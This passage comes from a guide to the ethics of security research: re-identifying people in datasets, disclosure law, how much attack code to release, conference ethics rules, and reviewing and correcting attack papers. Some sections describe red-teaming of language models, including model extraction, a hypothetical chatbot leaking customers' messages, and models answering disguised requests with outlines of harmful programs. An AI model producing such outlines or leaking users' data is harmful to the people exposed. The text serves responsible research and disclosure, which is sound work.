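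Both teams also ran experiments in which they already knew the answers. Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then tried to re-identify them. The system named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. The experiment exposed nobody who had been hiding their identity, but such people are probably harder to find than those who share it openly.

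Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking names and similar details gave limited protection. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of a sample of 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified before. These success rates should not be applied to the 1,250 real participants, because everyone behind the synthetic interviews had a web page and success varied widely by occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors.

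The synthetic interviews also showed how attacks can harm bystanders. When a search found the right person but the model chose another answer, the model named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Some of Li's interviewees had criticised colleagues or described using AI in ways their employers might forbid, so publishing a wrong name could damage a stranger's career. Researchers should protect unconfirmed names as carefully as confirmed ones.

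### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Example | Cost in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using one's own records, or those of people who consent | Teague's search for herself | Few people, who may be untypical or absent from the data |
| Synthetic or planted records | Wen and Li's interviews | Measures the method, not how many real people are exposed |
| Confirmation by the data holder | Aircloak's check of the loan statuses | Depends on a company or agency with an interest in the answer |
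| Minimal checking | Culnane and colleagues' 43 queries, with one person running all the sensitive ones | Too few cases for a reliable rate |
| Deleting matches afterwards | Destroying the list of names once the holder has checked it | Nobody can recheck the matches later |
| Redacting text and figures | Altered personal details in Lermen and colleagues' example | Readers can't judge how good the match was |
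| Ethics-board review | Approval for Lermen and colleagues, and for Wen and Li | No direct cost, but approval doesn't make a match more reliable |

Acquaintances of Narayanan and Shmatikov also gave them their own Netflix rating histories, and the pair found two of these people in the released data. Netflix had said that it altered the data, but at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one person and 5 of 229 for the other. This was a sound way to check Netflix's claim, but it is weak evidence of what a stranger could do, since a stranger would not have the full history.

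Redaction has to cover more than the name. To show how revealing the ratings were, the Netflix paper listed eight titles from one IMDb user's record and commented on the person's likely politics, religion and attitudes to sexuality. According to the paper's own measurements, eight titles could be enough for a reader with the dataset to find the record. An invented example would have made the same point without this risk.

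Planted records are useful when the data holder commissions a test before release. An outsider can't add them to a dataset that is already public, so has to combine other safeguards. They could measure the method's accuracy on synthetic records, search for a few real people, and ask the holder to confirm the matches. One confirmed match is enough to refute a guarantee of anonymity, and further searches only expose more people.

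The resulting paper could include a statement like this:

> We used public information to search the dataset for 40 people. Five had exactly one matching record. We sent the record numbers to the agency, which confirmed two, rejected one and did not answer about the other two. We have deleted the names. We do not know what share of the dataset an attacker could identify.

### The law on re-identification

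In the United Kingdom, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the controller, the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. A bounty like Aircloak's would normally supply that consent.

Researchers who re-identify people without consent may have a defence under section 172 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They must have been testing whether the de-identification worked, without intending to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must have reasonably believed that the test was in the public interest. They must also notify the Information Commissioner or the controller without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification where feasible. A team that spends three weeks confirming a match before telling anyone could lose this defence, so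 reporting the match at once as unconfirmed is safer. The government's legislation website lists amendments to the Act that it has not yet added to the text, so researchers should check sections 171 and 172 before they begin.

Australia considered a harsher law after the health-data release. In September 2016, Culnane's team found that it could decrypt the ID numbers of doctors and other suppliers. It told the health department, which took the dataset offline. The government soon announced that it would make re-identifying published government data a crime. According to Computerworld's *Government hasn't given up on 're-identification' bill*, the attorney-general, George Brandis, also wanted to outlaw publishing a re-identified dataset and encouraging others to re-identify data.

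The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Re-identification Offence) Bill 2016* (2017), a digest for legislators, records that Brandis's bill was introduced on 12 October but that its offences would apply retrospectively from 29 September. Culnane and colleagues objected that researchers could begin an investigation legally and then find that reporting the results meant confessing to a crime. The bill exempted government bodies and others the minister might designate, but it had no general exemption for research. In a dissent published by the Parliament of Australia, Labor and Greens senators called the bill disproportionate and complained that it ignored agencies that release poorly de-identified data.

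The bill never became law. Culnane and colleagues reported their findings about patients to the department in December 2016 and published them a year later. Australia's privacy regulator concluded that the patients were not "reasonably identifiable" in the legal sense, but the team maintained that it had confidently re-identified several of them. The government held the names and could have settled the factual part of the dispute by checking the seven records. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the team reported re-identifying people in a second dataset, from the state of Victoria, and called its release a predictable result of the federal government's refusal to deal with the first.

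## Deciding how much of the attack to release

Researchers who attack a deployed system can release some parts of their work and hold back others, and each part helps defenders, reviewers and attackers in different ways. For example, a team that re-identifies a patient should keep the name out of its paper, but it still has to decide whether to publish the program that found the record.

| Part | Use to a defender | Use to a reviewer | Use to an attacker |
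|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | A reason to prepare for a repair | Almost none, with nothing to check | A reason to start looking |
| Product and version | Can switch it off or replace it | Can judge how many people the result concerns | Knows where to look |
| Mechanism | Can design a repair and examine similar systems | Can check the reasoning | Can often rebuild the attack |
| Aggregate results | Can judge the urgency | Can spot impossible figures | Can judge whether the attack is worth the effort |
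| Code | Can test a repair | Can rerun the experiment | Saves the work of rebuilding |
| Working inputs | Can add them to a filter or a test set | Can try them on the live system | Needs no skill |
| Recovered data | Can work out whom to warn | Can confirm that the recovery is genuine | Has the secrets without attacking anything |

Aggregate results can be surprisingly useful to a reviewer. Sabre's published accuracy figures were enough to show that its evaluation was wrong, before anyone ran its code. Researchers seldom need to release the data they recover, because the vendor can confirm it, as OpenAI did for Carlini's team.

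Withholding a detail doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. The same team withheld the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for another version of the model soon afterwards. Hall and colleagues mention that some AI researchers have been told to redact their findings. A redaction may protect users or only the vendor, so a paper should identify who asked for it.

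### Openness and its limits

Sharing an attack's code can settle disputes that describing the attack can't. After the attackers shared their code, the Glaze team acknowledged that noisy upscaling produced better images than the team's own tests had shown.

Releasing code makes some results easier to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) compares two attacks from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One recovers the keys of a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, within a few hours. Anyone can run the program and see whether the keys work. The other, a faster attack on a cut-down version of the cipher AES, is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the team proved the right theorem. Attacks on machine learning differ in much the same way. Anyone can compare a reconstructed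 X-ray with the original, but to check a membership test that does slightly better than chance, a reviewer needs to see the scores and know how the team chose its non-members.

Publishing the mechanism also lets people find other systems with the same weakness. Hall and colleagues give the example of SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The researchers who broke it reported that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for protecting data against quantum computers.

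Lent and colleagues argue that defenders need published code more than attackers do, because criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy with alerts and repairs. Of the 80 papers in their survey, 36% were "functionally closed-source", although this figure doesn't show how many teams withheld their code on purpose. Their argument is plausible for a criminal group with programmers, though it is weaker for someone who can paste a prompt into a chatbot but couldn't have written it.

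Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main protection, but they concede that a well-built system is harder to attack if the attacker must first find out how it works. They also don't ask researchers to publish every detail. By that standard, a team can reasonably withhold attack code while the vendor prepares a repair, but a vendor can't justify leaving a chatbot unrepaired on the grounds that few people know the prompt. Hall and colleagues also cite Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix what they find.

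The case for withholding details of an attack is strongest when nobody can repair the system and misuse would cause severe harm. If a prompt gets a model to give instructions for making a chemical weapon, researchers can report which models failed and how often without printing the prompt.

Repairing a broken method for encoding X-rays can't protect data already released, but hospitals can stop using the method. They need its name and the finding at once. They don't need the attack code, which would help anyone who had downloaded the encodings, but the method's designers do need it to check the claim. The team could publish the warning immediately and at first send the code only to the designers and reviewers, although this achieves little if others can easily program the attack themselves. Lent and colleagues advise researchers who can't release their code to ask whether they should publish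 at all, and in this case the team should.

### USENIX's rule on artifacts

Some conferences now ask authors to justify what they withhold. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX required authors to submit each paper with its artifacts (the code, data and other material needed to evaluate it) and to list them in an appendix called "Open Science". Authors could withhold something if, for example, a licence forbade sharing it or attackers could misuse a method "before defenses are deployed", but they had to explain why in the appendix.

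The exception suits a flaw that a vendor is repairing. If no defence will ever exist, authors could claim the exception indefinitely, and USENIX doesn't address this case. It also made acceptance conditional on anything supplied at submission staying publicly available. A team that uploaded dangerous code only for the reviewers could therefore have agreed to publish it, so it would be wise to ask the chairs first.

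The exception applies only to artifacts. USENIX still expected every paper on the security of machine learning to describe the threat by specifying the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is.

### Restricted sets and confidential review

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested whether language models would act on disguised or indirect requests, and some answered with outlines of harmful programs. Schwarz published the test procedure, edited prompts, scoring rules and summary figures, but made the full transcripts available only to the affected vendors and, in confidence, to reviewers.

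In the public version, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and system calls with placeholders but kept the order of the steps, so readers can see what kind of answer the model gave. A competent programmer could probably fill in some of the placeholders, so they mainly stop people who can't program.

Sharing an attack with reviewers also carries a risk. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma posed by Kohno and colleagues, in which a reviewer finds that an anonymous manuscript describes a severe vulnerability in their employer's software. Telling the employer would protect its users but breach the confidentiality of peer review. USENIX told reviewers to treat submissions as confidential, but its list of conflicts of interest covered ties to the authors or their funders, not to the company whose product they had attacked. Lent and colleagues suggest that the dilemma might never arise if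 the authors planned from the start to warn the vendor.

If there is no vendor to warn and criminals would probably exploit the flaw, researchers can give the details only to a computer emergency response team or another trusted group.

### Proving later what the archive contained

Readers who can't see a restricted archive may suspect that the researchers will alter it before anyone checks. A cryptographic commitment removes that worry by using a hash, the kind of short fingerprint used to detect swapped pictures in image datasets. It has two steps.

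1. The team joins a long random string r to the archive d and computes the hash of the result,

   c = H(r ‖ d).

It prints c in the paper and keeps r and d private. With SHA-256, a common hash function, c is 64 characters long, and nobody can feasibly recover the archive from it.

2. When a dispute arises, the team gives r and d to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the result matches the printed c, the archive is the one the team had when it published. Any change to the archive would almost certainly have produced a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second archive with the same one.

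The random string prevents guessing. If a team published a hash of only the vulnerable product's name, a reader could hash the names of fifty likely products and see which one matched.

It often makes sense to commit to each file separately. With a hash for each of its 120 attempts, the team that attacked the pharmacy's assistant could reveal one disputed transcript and keep the others private.

A commitment shows that the data existed by a certain date and haven't changed since, but not that they are genuine, because a team can commit to invented transcripts just as easily. Schwarz offers a commitment to reviewers and vendors, but other readers could use it only if they also had the hash from the start, which the paper could have printed in one line.

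### A warning that named no algorithm

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they withheld the method and the names of the algorithms. They mostly described the scope of the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies added that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of those standards.

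That last exclusion cleared up confusion over whether a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) concerned the old algorithms or the newer standards replacing them. On 30 November, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards. Two days later, the NSA warned of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

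In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 December that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether the centre had checked the mathematics itself.

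Others guessed at the missing names, and a company that relied on RSA could have found support that week for either panic or calm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) recorded some of the guesses the same day. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the threat covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, but that RSA might be fine as a stopgap. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048.

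*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but in another joined two other agencies in finding no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true of a serious weakness that few people can yet exploit, but neither notice gave enough detail to tell.

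Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, so its owners had a particular reason to want the names. The price fell sharply after the NSA's notice. On 5 December, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Two days later, *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Bitcoin had lost 20% in a week and that the statement had apparently done little to help.

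These prices are poor evidence about the effect of withholding the names. Tangermann's figure for 7 December, about $46,500, is higher than both prices from 5 December. Bitcoin had also been falling since September, and it might have fallen further if the companies had named elliptic curves.

### Stating scope without giving away the method

In July, Anthropic described attacks on HAWK and AES, but those findings affected no system in use. When a system is deployed, researchers can ask whether each detail would change what a defender does and how much it would narrow an attacker's search.

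Stating that the attack doesn't affect NIST's new standards tells organisations what they can safely move to and gives an attacker little help. Whether to name the affected algorithm is harder to decide. An organisation that can move directly to the new standards doesn't need the name, but one that can't move for another year needs to know whether RSA is safe in the meantime. If it guesses wrong, it may switch to the weaker system.

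An attacker already had a short list of candidates. The NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, so Valsorda had even inferred that the attack ran on ordinary ones. But outsiders can't judge whether the companies were right to withhold the name, because that depends on how easily a specialist could find the weakness after learning where to look.

In machine learning, stating what access an attack requires can reveal most of the method. If Carlini's team had announced in January 2024 that its model-extraction attack needed both logit bias and log-probabilities, a specialist might well have worked out the rest. A vaguer announcement that ordinary customers could recover part of some commercial models would have given customers nothing they could act on, so the team lost little by staying silent until the vendors had changed their interfaces.

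The pharmacy's assistant is different because its operators can protect customers by switching conversation memory off. That advice hints at where the fault lies, but the developer has refused to repair it and operators have no other protection. The team could therefore publish the following on 4 May:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant can show one customer another customer's messages when conversation memory is on. Operators should switch memory off. Using two accounts of our own, we obtained planted messages in 21 of 60 attempts with memory on and in none of 60 with it off. We are withholding the wording of our requests until 3 July or until the developer repairs the fault, whichever comes first. The developer and the reviewers have all 120 transcripts, and we print a hash of each one below.

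## Reviewing an attack paper and correcting the record

The reviewers of the pharmacy paper have all 120 transcripts, but they still have to judge whether the title and abstract claim more than the transcripts support. A reviewer can do this in six steps.

1. Find the strongest sentence in the title and abstract, which is usually the one that covers the most systems or people.
2. Locate the experiment that supports it.
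3. Compare the attacker in the sentence with the attacker in the experiment.
4. Check that the measure supports the sentence, and work out what a useless test would have scored.
5. Check whom the authors notified, when, and what answer they got.
6. Ask for a narrower claim or a new experiment, or recommend rejection.

### The steps applied to one submission

Suppose that a conference receives this submission about WardChat, an invented chatbot that answers patients' questions:

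> **Hospital Chatbots Reveal Who Was a Patient.** Hospitals train chatbots on letters to patients. We show that anyone who can talk to WardChat can tell with 94% accuracy whether a given person's letter was in its training data.

The title is the broadest claim. It covers all hospital chatbots, but the authors studied at most one. The reviewer can note this and move on to the last sentence of the abstract, which an experiment could support.

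But the authors never tested WardChat. They trained an open-weight model with ten passes over 2,000 letters, because WardChat's maker had described a similar method. Their attacker had the complete letter and could see the probability the model gave each word, whereas WardChat's users see only its answers.

The attack flagged 40 of 100 letters from the training data and 60 of 1,900 other letters, so it classified 1,880 of the 2,000 correctly, or 94%. A test that flagged no letters would have scored 95%. The attack does detect something, since it flagged 40% of the training letters and only 3.2% of the others, but the paper's choice of accuracy as its measure hides this result.

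They also write that they will tell WardChat's maker once the conference accepts the paper. Their abstract implies that hospitals are exposing patients now. If they believe that, they should already have told the maker.

Narrowing the claim is enough if the result is still worth publishing. Here the narrower claim would be that a model trained repeatedly on a small set of letters can reveal its training data to somebody who has a letter and can see word probabilities. Reviewers may well find that too close to earlier work on membership inference. The paper would then need a new experiment, which the authors can run without using patient data if the maker lends them a copy of WardChat trained on invented letters. If they can neither narrow the claim to something publishable nor run the experiment, the reviewer should recommend rejection. The review might read as follows.

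> The authors claim that anyone who can talk to WardChat can tell whose letters it was trained on. They tested a different model, and their attacker saw word probabilities that WardChat does not show. I would raise my score if they repeated the attack through the chat window on a copy of WardChat trained on invented letters. Without that test, the title and abstract should name only the model they trained. Either way, they should replace the 94% with the two error rates and tell WardChat's maker about their findings now.

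In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages reviewers to state in this way what would raise or lower a score. Authors can report new results in their response, but reviewers still base their recommendation on the original submission. USENIX abolished major revisions for its 2026 security symposium. Reviewers there can accept a paper on condition that the authors clarify the text or discuss its limitations within about two weeks, which is enough time to narrow a claim but seldom enough to run a new experiment. Asking for an experiment therefore usually means rejecting the paper, and under the 2027 rules authors can't resubmit a paper in the second cycle if USENIX rejected it in the first.

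A hostile reviewer can turn a careful scope statement into a list of objections, because it lists what the authors did not test. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. If reviewers ignore this advice, the next team will leave what it did not test out of its paper.

NeurIPS recommends that reviewers run submitted code only in an isolated environment. It allows them to use only an approved language model, and only on some papers. A reviewer who pasted an unpublished attack into a commercial chatbot could be revealing it to a company whose product the attack affects.

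### Ethics rules at USENIX and NeurIPS

| | USENIX Security 2026 | USENIX Security 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors write | A mandatory appendix of up to one page | An optional appendix, strongly encouraged | Answers in the paper checklist |
| Who examines the ethics | All reviewers | All reviewers, who may ask for more information | Ethics reviewers, if a reviewer or area chair flags the paper |
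| Who can reject on ethical grounds | The chairs, without review, if the appendix is missing or inadequate; otherwise the committee | The chairs and the committee | The program chairs, in extreme cases; ethics reviewers only comment |

For the 2026 appendix, USENIX expected an analysis based on stakeholders, the people and organisations that the research or its publication could affect. Authors had to describe the possible harms to each, including rights violations that cause no tangible damage, and separate the risks they had reduced from those that remained. They then had to explain why they had gone ahead with the research and, separately, why they wanted to publish it. USENIX warned that approval from a university ethics board was no substitute for this analysis, and that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

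In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the groups that security researchers most often affect. For the WardChat paper, the list would include the patients who received the letters, the hospitals, the maker, the research team and anyone who might misuse the attack, such as an insurer. One of their worked examples is a tool from their own laboratory that finds flaws in the network software of embedded devices. They point out that criminals could use it on software the team never examined, and the same is true of most attack code.

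USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability to the vendor as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait, and to state in the paper whom they had told and what had happened. Under the 2025 guidelines, USENIX could reject a paper or ask for revisions if its authors had neither reported the vulnerability before submission nor justified the delay. In 2026, USENIX dropped the option to revise. The plan to tell WardChat's maker after acceptance would have put the paper at risk of rejection in either year.

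Near the end of the 2026 call, USENIX added advice for work on machine learning. The symposium is about the security of systems, so the chairs reject papers that matter only to machine-learning specialists. A study of robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. For example, a paper on how fog confuses a traffic-sign classifier would be out of scope, while one on stickers that somebody puts on the signs could qualify. Authors also had to discuss how general and practical their attack was. An honest discussion in the WardChat paper had to include the fact that real users don't see word probabilities.

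At NeurIPS, a reviewer who is unsure about an ethical problem flags the paper and waits for the ethics reviewers' comments before lowering the score. The authors can see and answer those comments. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's status if the authors broke its code. Under that code, authors should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. An attack team can therefore still study a badly anonymised dataset after its owner has taken it down.

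### What mandatory ethics sections achieved

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences handle ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers, the earliest from 1998, and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, in a single sentence. It made an ethics section mandatory for 2025, and over 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. That rate mostly reflects authors overlooking a new rule, so it doesn't measure how much of the submitted research was unethical.

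More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their work. One argued that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them, which is the best reason for requiring the section of everyone. But several interviewees warned that strict enforcement leads to mere compliance, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. We can't tell from the study how common this is, because it had only 20 interviewees, who may care more about ethics than most.

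Three of the four conferences also have ethics committees. Reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question the authors, and the committee makes a recommendation to the chairs. Flagging is the weakest step, because a reviewer focused on the mathematics may not notice that the authors tested a live service. Hantke and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of unflagged papers. They also report that one interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

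They recommend keeping ethics sections mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions. For 2027, USENIX instead made the appendix optional, explaining that established research methods should need little analysis and that effort should go to new or substantial risks. This is reasonable for a paper that proves a theorem about a cipher, but attack papers on deployed systems should still include facts that a reviewer can check, such as the date of the report to the vendor, the vendor's reply, and whose accounts the team used. A general paragraph about beneficence is not enough, because a language model can write a plausible one.

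### Incentives to attack and to defend

Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack can count as new because it applies a known technique to a new product, and every new chatbot is another target. The designers of a defence have to show that it withstands attackers who adapt to it and that it doesn't make the system much slower or less accurate. Even then, a later paper may overturn the result. Some defences also need new hardware or changes to production systems that a university group can't make.

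The best evidence that security reviewers prefer attacks is the difference between conferences. Among the papers that Zhang's 16 surveys cite, attacks outnumber defences by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security and by 3 to 1 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, while NeurIPS has slightly more defences than attacks. But researchers may also be more likely to send their attacks to security conferences, and we can't tell which explanation is right because Zhang didn't count rejected papers. The ratios also depend on which surveys are included, since one cites 172 attacks and 5 defences and another cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

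Zhang considers two objections. First, a field may need to understand its threats before it can defend against them, though this is less convincing for topics researchers have studied for years. Second, the shortage may be in turning published defences into working products, in which case more defence papers would not help much. Companies also keep many of their defences private, so the literature probably understates how much defensive work exists.

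Researchers who attack defences can reply that most defences are tested only by their designers, so the field needs more outside attacks on defences, regardless of the total number of attacks. Zhang's data don't show whether most defences go untested by outsiders, because they don't record which attacks were aimed at a published defence. But Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their designers' tests, which shows why outside tests matter.

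Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that papers criticising earlier research are often harder to get past reviewers, who may not care about the earlier work or may have ties to its authors. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. If they are right, another attack on a new chatbot may be easier to publish than the first independent test of an old defence that hospitals already use.

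### False claims that reviewers missed

Reviewers sometimes accept defences that don't work, and some of these papers win awards. In 2022, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, gave an Outstanding Paper award to *Privacy for Free*. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a much smaller synthetic one, produces models that are both accurate and private. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Carlini and two co-authors replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and did worse than the standard method, DP-SGD. They also found that one assumption in the proof was stronger than its conclusion.

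A reviewer would have needed new experiments to discover the weak privacy, but could have found the faulty assumption by reading the proof. Sabre's reviewers could similarly have noticed its impossible accuracy figures. Checking for such contradictions is therefore a good use of a reviewer's limited time.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and that the number of submissions has grown much faster than the number of people qualified to review them. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as it had received less than a decade earlier. Nobody can calculate how often reviewers miss a false claim from the known cases, because these were discovered only after somebody retested the work.

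### Correcting a published paper

When a vendor repairs a vulnerability, the authors should add a dated note and leave the original result in place, since it was true of the version they tested. The pharmacy team might add this one:

> Added 10 June 2026: The developer released version 4.3 on 2 June. On 8 June, we repeated our test with conversation memory on and obtained planted messages in 0 of 60 attempts. Our test could have missed a success rate below about 5%. Version 4.2 is still vulnerable. We have now published the wording of our requests.

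If the authors made a mistake, they need to publish a revised version that states what was wrong, which figures changed and whether the conclusion still holds. They should also change the title if it no longer fits. It helps to write directly to the vendor and to any users known to have acted on the result, because people rarely return to a paper they have already read.

Papers in conference proceedings are difficult to correct. NeurIPS allows only minor changes, for a short time after the conference. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper or to make its authors withdraw it. A corrected preprint may then circulate beside an uncorrected official version, so authors should put the correction at the top of every copy they control and at the top of the code's page.

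Critics of somebody else's paper have even fewer options. They can post a comment on the review site of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, but few people will see it. A blog post may reach more readers, but no independent expert has checked it, and the side with more followers may win the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples that has 2% as many citations as the original. This gap suggests that many people who cite the original have never seen the critique, though it proves little by itself because most papers have far fewer citations than a famous one.

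A published reply is most useful when it includes the other side's answer, because readers can then see which measurements both sides accept, as they could in the disputes over InstaHide and Glaze. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' responses, so a reader who doubts a claim can check whether a reviewer raised the same doubt.

### Replications and a proposed track for refutations

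For 2026, USENIX invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", including studies of why an experiment fails to replicate. USENIX lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes in its 2027 call and gives no reason. A team that breaks an old defence with a new adaptive attack can presumably still submit an ordinary attack paper. A team that retests many defences might fit the category USENIX kept for systematising existing knowledge. The change hurts teams that carefully repeat one experiment and either confirm it or find a plain error.

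Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Unlike most reproducibility projects, it would also accept critiques of papers whose results are reproducible but don't support their conclusions. Their example is a set of papers predicting that generative models would rapidly degrade as they learned from other models' output. The experiments trained each new model only on the output of the latest one. When other researchers mixed in real data, they found little or no degradation. Overstated attack papers often have the same fault. Their experiments are correct, but their abstracts leave out the conditions under which the results hold.

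Reviewers for the track would ask whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, and whether it addressed a central claim of an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Reviewing might not be anonymous, because critics often need to cite public exchanges with the authors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. Main tracks already accept some important refutations, and a special track might attract hostile or trivial ones. A refutation can also be wrong, as the first report on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence was. To guard against this, they suggest strict reviewing standards, possibly several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers, and a special role in the review for the original authors. A refutation posted on a blog gets none of these checks, so the risk of error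 is a weak argument against the track. The risk of trivial submissions is harder to assess without a trial, which they also suggest.

NeurIPS published the proposal among its position papers in 2025. For 2026 it made a smaller change, adding "Negative Results" to the contribution types authors can choose in the main track, for papers whose main contribution lies "in understanding a negative result". It set a high standard for significance and originality. A paper explaining why a whole family of defences fails might meet that standard, but one reporting a coding error in a single influential paper might not. The label affects how reviewers apply their criteria, but it doesn't attach a correction to the paper that needs one.

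### Results that nobody can rerun

Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can test exactly the same files ten years later. A commercial model runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can withdraw it, or can retrain it, add a filter or restrict the interface, often while keeping the same product name. In March 2024, for instance, OpenAI changed its interface, which made it impossible to repeat the extraction of its models' last layer at the original price.

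A failed rerun is then hard to interpret. The original claim may have been false, the vendor may have repaired the fault, an unrelated update may have disrupted the attack, or the failure may be bad luck. The pharmacy attack worked in only 35% of attempts, so a few failures could be chance. If that rate still held, twenty failures in a row would occur in only about one in 5,500 sets of twenty attempts. They would show that something was different, but not whether the developer had changed the assistant or the team had misreported its results.

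Early notice to vendors makes it even harder for reviewers to reproduce an attack. USENIX expected authors to report a vulnerability before submitting the paper, and a vendor that responds well may fix it before any reviewer tries the attack. In the second cycle for 2027, more than three months pass between submission and decision. A reviewer whose rerun fails should therefore check the dated transcripts and the vendor's reply before doubting the authors.

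Authors can save complete transcripts with dates and version numbers, and ask the vendor to confirm the result while the affected version still exists. They can also run the same attack on an open-weight model so that others can check that the method works as described, although this doesn't prove anything about the commercial product.

An attack paper should state its claim in the past tense, with a date, as in "In March 2026, version 4.2 showed one customer another's messages." A present-tense claim such as "the assistant leaks messages" may be false within a week if the developer replaces the assistant. The developer should not tell customers that the leak is gone until it has tested new wordings of the attack as well as the published ones.
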